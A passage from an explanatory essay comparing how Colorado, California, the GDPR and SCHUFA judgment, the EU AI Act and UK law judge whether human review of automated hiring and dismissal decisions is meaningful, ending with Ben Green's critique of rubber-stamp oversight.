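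The Attorney General's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind the office later. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an extra post. That is roughly 800 hours of work a year to cover every employer, landlord and lender in the state that uses these tools. Although the department can also draw on its existing staff, most companies will probably never have to produce their evidence.

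### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. A tool is covered if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

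To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The delivery company's clerk does not count as involved because she looked at no other information, so legally the AI made the decision.

A genuine review takes the tool out of California's regulations, while in Colorado the company first has to overcome a presumption. For a tool that is covered, a California business must give notice before using it and, on request, explain how it produced its output. The business must also either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for tools used solely to assess whether applicants can do a job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The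 delivery company might rely on it, but a tool that confuses renewal dates with issue dates may not be working for its purpose.

A separate Californian law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes its terms, based on law firms' summaries. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with information such as personnel records, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the employer uses a corroborated output, the worker receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result.

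Requiring outside evidence is sensible, but asking a reviewer to "corroborate" the AI's answer prompts her to look for facts that support it instead of facts against it. The supporting information may also come from the system that produced the answer. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon's software once generated dismissal warnings from data on how long warehouse workers' scanners sat idle, and that the company said supervisors could override it. A supervisor who checked a warning against the same scanner data would confirm the calculation but would not learn, for example, that the worker had been helping an injured colleague.

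Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. If a proper review takes half an hour and costs $25, an employer that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless the chance of a fine exceeded 5%. Most employers have other reasons to avoid wrongful dismissals, but the penalty adds little to those reasons.

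### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's default rule is stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

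Under the guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still based "solely" on automated processing if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

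In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that supply the scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, credit agencies could avoid Article 22 because they don't refuse the loans themselves, and lenders often couldn't explain the scores.

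The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but lenders' decisions could also match the score often because their own analysis reached the same result. A company that wants to show that its staff don't draw strongly on a score would do better to compare their decisions with and without it.

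The delivery company clerk's confirmation looks like the token involvement described in the guidelines. If an outside supplier runs the AI, the supplier's "Not eligible" may itself be an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. The company could argue that it needs automation to handle a very large number of applications before signing a contract, an exception that may apply to recruitment under the guidelines. If that exception applied, the company would have to offer the driver real human intervention. If no exception applies, the refusal breaches Article 22.

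When review adds nothing, the earlier advice to classify automatically and label the record is sound for expense categories and most incident reports. But if a decision significantly affects someone in the EU, an office needs either a legal basis for automating it or a human review that works.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that filters job applications and systems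 that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 covers system design and doesn't define when a decision counts as a person's. A supplier could provide a clear override button and a warning about automation bias, and the clerk could still spend 20 seconds on each application and confirm every answer. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since most participants in the third Deusto experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes but often followed its wrong suggestions anyway. The delivery company's greater risk would come from Article 26, because a clerk with 20 seconds per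 application hardly has the support it requires.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter, but two people who look at the same suggested match may make the same mistake.

### The UK regulator's test

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Companies can make significant decisions this way more freely than in the EU, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

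According to the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, human involvement is meaningful only if reviewers take an active part and don't just routinely apply the AI's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available data, and take account of additional factors. The ICO names automation bias as a reason a review may fail this test. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

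The ICO also expects organisations to have evidence, although it has no presumption as specific as Colorado's. Its guidance goes further than the other regimes by suggesting ways to test whether reviewers' input makes a difference.

### The same 20 seconds under each rule

| Rule | What it looks for | How the clerk's review measures up | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Evidence of independent analysis, time, authority and expertise | She had authority, but no time, and analysed nothing else | The law applies: explain the refusal and, where reasonable, offer a review without AI |
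| California privacy regulations | Someone who understands the output, analyses other relevant information and can change the decision | She looked at no other information | The AI made the decision: give notice and access, and an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies |
| California SB 947 | Supporting information before discipline or dismissal | The law doesn't cover applicants; if she had confirmed a current driver's dismissal, she would have corroborated nothing | It could not use the output to dismiss a current driver |
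| GDPR Article 22 | Real influence by a competent person who considers all the relevant data | Token involvement | The refusal is unlawful without an exception; with one, the driver can usually demand human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | A system that people can oversee, and trained staff with authority and support | The time limit undermines her oversight | A possible breach of the duty to support her, but the refusal isn't automatically invalid |
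| UK data protection law | Active, informed involvement by someone who can disagree | Probably not meaningful | The company may automate in most cases, but must provide the safeguards |

If she had opened the scan, noticed the issue date and still confirmed "Not eligible" because the AI's answer seemed so certain, the driver would be no better off. Yet she might formally pass several of these tests, because she would have spent time on the file, looked at other evidence and had the authority to disagree.

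### Do these rules make weak oversight respectable?

The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to that person.

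SmarterArticles describes two earlier ideas that support parts of his argument. In 2019, Ben Wagner used "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, and warned that rules written for fully automated decisions then no longer apply. That year, Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

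Defenders of the newer rules can reply to Wagner that companies now have to produce evidence of the review, and this is a good answer. Under Colorado's presumption, a token review no longer exempts a tool from the law, and European authorities and the ICO treat token reviews much the same way. Evidence of the reviewer's time and authority also gives the clerk some protection, because it would show that the company gave her only 20 seconds.

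Colorado's list is a weaker answer to Green's claim that people can't do the job. It covers the conditions of the review, but people can work under good conditions and still follow wrong suggestions, as even very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. A written justification doesn't prove independent thought either, since most analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments in theirs.

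The evidence also comes late. In Colorado, a company may not have to show anyone its records unless an applicant asks for a review or the Attorney General investigates. The driver has to suspect a mistake before he can challenge it, which is why Kerry Thornhill argues, in a comment published by Contestability, that a right to review needs more than an invitation to appeal. The driver could at least take a GDPR complaint to a regulator and to court himself, as the applicant in the SCHUFA case did.

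Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show with empirical evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve that justification. Requiring public approval of every screening tool would be excessive for a private employer, but requiring empirical evidence is more practical. A company could measure how many wrong "Not eligible" answers its clerks catch before it relies on the clerks' checks, and regulators could ask for that figure alongside the records of time and authority. None of the provisions in the table expressly requires this measurement.
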